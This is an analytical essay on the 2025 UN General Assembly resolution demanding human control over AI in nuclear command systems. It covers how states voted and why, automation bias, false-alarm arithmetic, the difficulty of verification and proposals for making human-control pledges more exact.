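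Mexico introduced the resolution. *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (fundsforNGOs, 2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other leading sponsors. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this principle, put it into practice, and rule out systems able to "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also invites them to tell other governments about these measures, as far as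 national security allows. In the third, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth, it puts the subject on its agenda for the autumn of 2026.

The resolution is only a recommendation, despite the word "demands." Mexico told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the resolution would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

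The resolution is still broader than the national pledges. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the 2022 Western promise adds only the critical actions before and after that decision. The Assembly asked for human control over whole systems, which would include routine communications links and sensor feeds. A government that followed the resolution's second paragraph would also have to explain how it keeps humans in control, something Britain and France have largely avoided.

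The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor.

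Fewer governments than usual joined the Western powers in voting against the resolution on AI in nuclear command. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that a resolution on reducing nuclear danger passed in the same session by 117 to 50, with 11 abstentions. The AI resolution received almost the same number of votes in favor, so many governments that normally vote against such texts seem to have abstained on it. Japan abstained, and Australia voted in favor.

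### Why states with pledges voted against it

The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the text because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to RSIS. The complaint has some merit, since in the preamble the Assembly mentions opportunities for AI mainly in verifying disarmament and not, for example, in reducing false alarms.

But this does not explain why they voted against the resolution instead of abstaining. Japan also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities but abstained, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Australia and Switzerland made similar criticisms and voted in favor. The three governments were probably more bothered by the broad scope and the call to publish policies, since a British minister has refused to give even Parliament details of how AI is used in nuclear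 operations.

Changes to the wording might not have won over the nuclear-weapon states. Egypt voted in favor but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the text's original ambition and that those states still did not support it.

Russia openly objected to the forum. Its delegate said that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions, and that separating the subject from wider questions of strategic stability was counterproductive. He also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. The objection about definitions is reasonable, but Russia has helped to keep "human control" undefined by arguing for years that each state should choose its own form of it.

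The Western governments could hardly object to discussing human control in a large forum. They had written their own promise and presented it to the members of the NPT, and about 60 countries had endorsed it in Seoul. But supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons had written the UN text.

Another resolution voted on the same day covered military AI in general and arranged informal talks in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. Britain and France therefore seem willing to let the UN discuss military AI, but not to let it make demands about their nuclear forces.

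The United States objected more broadly, warning that the general resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under President Biden, so the change probably reflects the Trump administration's opposition to global rules on AI.

RSIS thinks the nuclear powers opposed Resolution 80/23 because even a non-binding text can create expectations about their behavior. That is plausible, since a government that considered the text meaningless could have abstained. A vote against also puts an objection on record in case other states later claim that a customary rule has formed.

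The United States repeated its promise the following May, and none of this shows that the three governments were abandoning theirs. They were willing to promise human control in their own words but didn't want other governments to decide what the promise required.

### The UN in 2026

The NPT review conference in May 2026 was the next chance for the nuclear powers and other states to agree on a common text. According to Perry World House, the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. The only statements on human control to come out of the conference were therefore national reports, including those of the United States, Russia and France.

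The subject was on the General Assembly's agenda again that autumn. A new vote may have taken place by early December, but if so, it seems to have attracted no public attention.

The parties to the ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from November 30 to December 4. On the last day, the 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended the conference, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it.

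None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, so their call is a recommendation to others, like most of the votes for Resolution 80/23. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway, citing Britain's new inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expansion of its compensation law. But both steps concern the victims of past tests, so they are weak evidence that the conference could change how either country runs its nuclear forces.

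### From a warning to an order

All these statements leave open what the human must do. The table follows a possible attack from the first warning to the launch of a response.

| Stage | What AI could do | What a person would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sort sensor data and discard signals that look harmless | Whether the remaining signals suggest an attack |
| Assessment | Estimate the chance of an attack, rank threats and predict targets | Whether to accept the estimate and alert the president |
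| Options | Draft possible strikes, predict their results and recommend one | Which options to show the president |
| Decision | Nothing, under the pledges | Whether to use nuclear weapons, and how |
| Transmission | Choose communications links and route the order | Whether the order is genuine |
| Launch | Prepare missiles and update their targets | Whether to carry out the order |

A government could use AI at every stage except the decision and still keep the promise made in Lima, and there is interest in doing so. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, who found that American, Chinese and Russian sources all discuss AI for early warning, for supporting command decisions and for targeting. Some Russian sources also describe a use for it in planning retaliation. These published discussions are better evidence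 of what experts and officials want than of what militaries have installed.

The earlier stages can largely determine the outcome before the president hears anything. If software rates an attack as 95 percent likely, an officer needs a strong reason to disagree. If the software drafts only military responses, the president may never consider waiting or calling the other side.

AI might also improve the information that reaches the president. ORF notes that better processing could reduce false alarms and help prevent an accidental launch. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show missile attacks that were not happening. Software that compared those displays with the raw sensor data might have detected the fault sooner.

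### When people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. RSIS warns that operators under pressure may rely too much on an AI recommendation because it can look more objective than a human one.

Psychologists ran experiments on this problem before today's AI existed. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported on a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and some followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid monitored better.

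In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned in training to trust the software.

Nuclear officers have sometimes been more skeptical. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles. He also distrusted the system because it was new. A more reliable system might be more dangerous in this respect, because officers who have never seen it fail have less reason to question it.

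A simple calculation shows why they should. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. The probability that an alarm is real is then

0.000001/(0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

About 99 percent of alarms would be false, even though the system is right on almost every day. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, about 91 percent of alarms would be real. Whether to believe an alarm therefore depends on a political judgment about how likely an attack was before the alarm. Petrov made this kind of judgment, and a president needs someone who will make it independently of the software.

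Designers cannot easily train AI to make that judgment, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. RSIS points out that the shortage of data and benchmarks makes accuracy hard to measure, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in use. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats.

Time pressure makes independent checks less likely. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Officers must confirm the attack and brief the president within that time, and any order has to reach the crews before the incoming warheads do. Suppose officers catch 90 of every 100 false alarms when they check each one themselves. If they have time to check only half and accept the rest, they catch 45, and the number that reach the president rises from 10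 to 55, although a human still approves every step.

*Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the ban treaty conference warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. In principle, AI could instead give the president more time to think, for example by cutting the time needed to analyze a warning from five minutes to one. But commanders could also use the four minutes saved to respond sooner, and a rival that expects this may speed up its own procedures. None of the pledges sets a minimum time for deliberation.

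They also don't cover every way AI could cause nuclear use. Pakistan said it abstained on Resolution 80/23 partly because the text left out risks beyond command systems. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) gives the example of autonomous conventional weapons that attack nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. This could happen even if humans controlled every nuclear decision on both sides.

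### Why outsiders cannot check the promise

Foreign sensors can detect a destructive missile test or a nuclear explosion, but not a change in the software that supports nuclear decisions. Even a nuclear strike would not reveal whether a person had made the decision freely or had simply approved a recommendation.

Inspectors with full access could answer only some of the questions. They could probably confirm that a launch order requires action by a person. They would find it harder to establish what the software does, because a government could replace it after they left, and because even an AI model's designers may not be able to predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar situation. Inspectors would have the most trouble finding out whether an officer would reject bad advice in a crisis. That depends on training, rank and the time available, and an officer who performs well in an exercise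 may behave differently in a real emergency.

No nuclear power is likely to grant such access anyway. Inspectors who learned how a warning system sorts signals could help their own government deceive it, and a map of the communications network would show where to attack it. This is an extreme form of the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman found in other arms control negotiations.

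Their model suggests which promises states would keep without inspections. A state that cheats normally risks losing the benefits of the deal once others find out. If nobody ever finds out, that risk disappears, and their condition for a deal without inspections becomes

δλG ≤ k

G is what the state gains from a successful breach, λ is the chance of success, δ discounts the future and k is the effort required. The state will keep its promise only if the expected gain from breaking it doesn't justify the effort.

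Leaders would gain very little from a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself, and it might kill them, so a promise not to build one should hold without inspections. Software that speeds up warning and planning is much more useful. If a stricter pledge banned it, each government would have a reason to cheat and would suspect its rivals of cheating too. On this reasoning, the current pledges can survive without verification because they require governments to give up so little.

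Outsiders have some indirect evidence, such as budgets, contracts, official testimony and leaks. The head of U.S. Strategic Command publicly told Congress that AI was integral to the command's work. Russia and China publish much less of this information, so an agreement that relied on public records would expose the United States more than its rivals.

### Proposals to make it more exact

One remedy is for governments to agree on a list of things AI may not do, such as sending a launch order, changing a target after the president has chosen it or serving as the only source for an attack warning. A government's own lawyers and auditors could apply such rules more easily than the phrase "actions critical to informing and executing" a decision. Arms Control Today suggests technical talks on "firebreaks," automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

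States would find it hard to agree on what to put on the list. They would readily rule out functions they don't want, such as an automatic launch, but American, Chinese and Russian sources all show interest in the warning and planning tools that could most distort a leader's decision. A military might also fear that an enemy could trigger a firebreak and prevent a legitimate response, and its rivals could not tell whether the firebreak was switched on. Lists and firebreaks would therefore be more useful as domestic rules, which internal inspectors can enforce, than as promises to other countries.

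Exchanges on testing look more promising. Governments could refer to the public standards for commercial AI that Perry World House mentions, without exposing secret programs. Each side could describe how it measures false alarms, or how it tests whether officers notice when the software is wrong, without handing over code or sensor data. Each government benefits if its rival's warning system makes fewer mistakes, so both have a reason to share good methods, as in an assurance game.

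Such exchanges would not prove that a country had applied the standards it described. Commercial tests may also be a poor guide to a nuclear warning system, which must recognize an event that has never happened. A government might withhold its best methods if they revealed how its sensors work. But even an incomplete exchange could help the less experienced side find its own errors.

A joint definition of human control would answer one of Russia's stated objections and Switzerland's criticism that the UN text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically. RSIS lists other open questions, including what counts as oversight and how to hold anyone accountable when the systems are secret. A useful definition would probably require that the person in control has the authority to refuse, enough time to consider the evidence and some information that did not pass through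 the AI software. Governments could discuss these conditions without revealing how their systems work.

Nuclear powers might settle for a definition of human control that every existing system already meets, because each would want wording that fits its own practice. Pakistan has said that these states differ in how they manage their command systems and how much they disclose. Even a weak definition would have some value, because other governments could ask whether a new system satisfied it.

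Arms Control Today also recommends that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would reduce time pressure more than any rule on software, because officers with hours to assess a warning can check the machine's output. Some of the change would also be visible, since satellites can often detect when bombers leave alert or mobile missiles return to their bases. But the United States wants to keep the option of launching under attack, and China appears to be acquiring the same ability.
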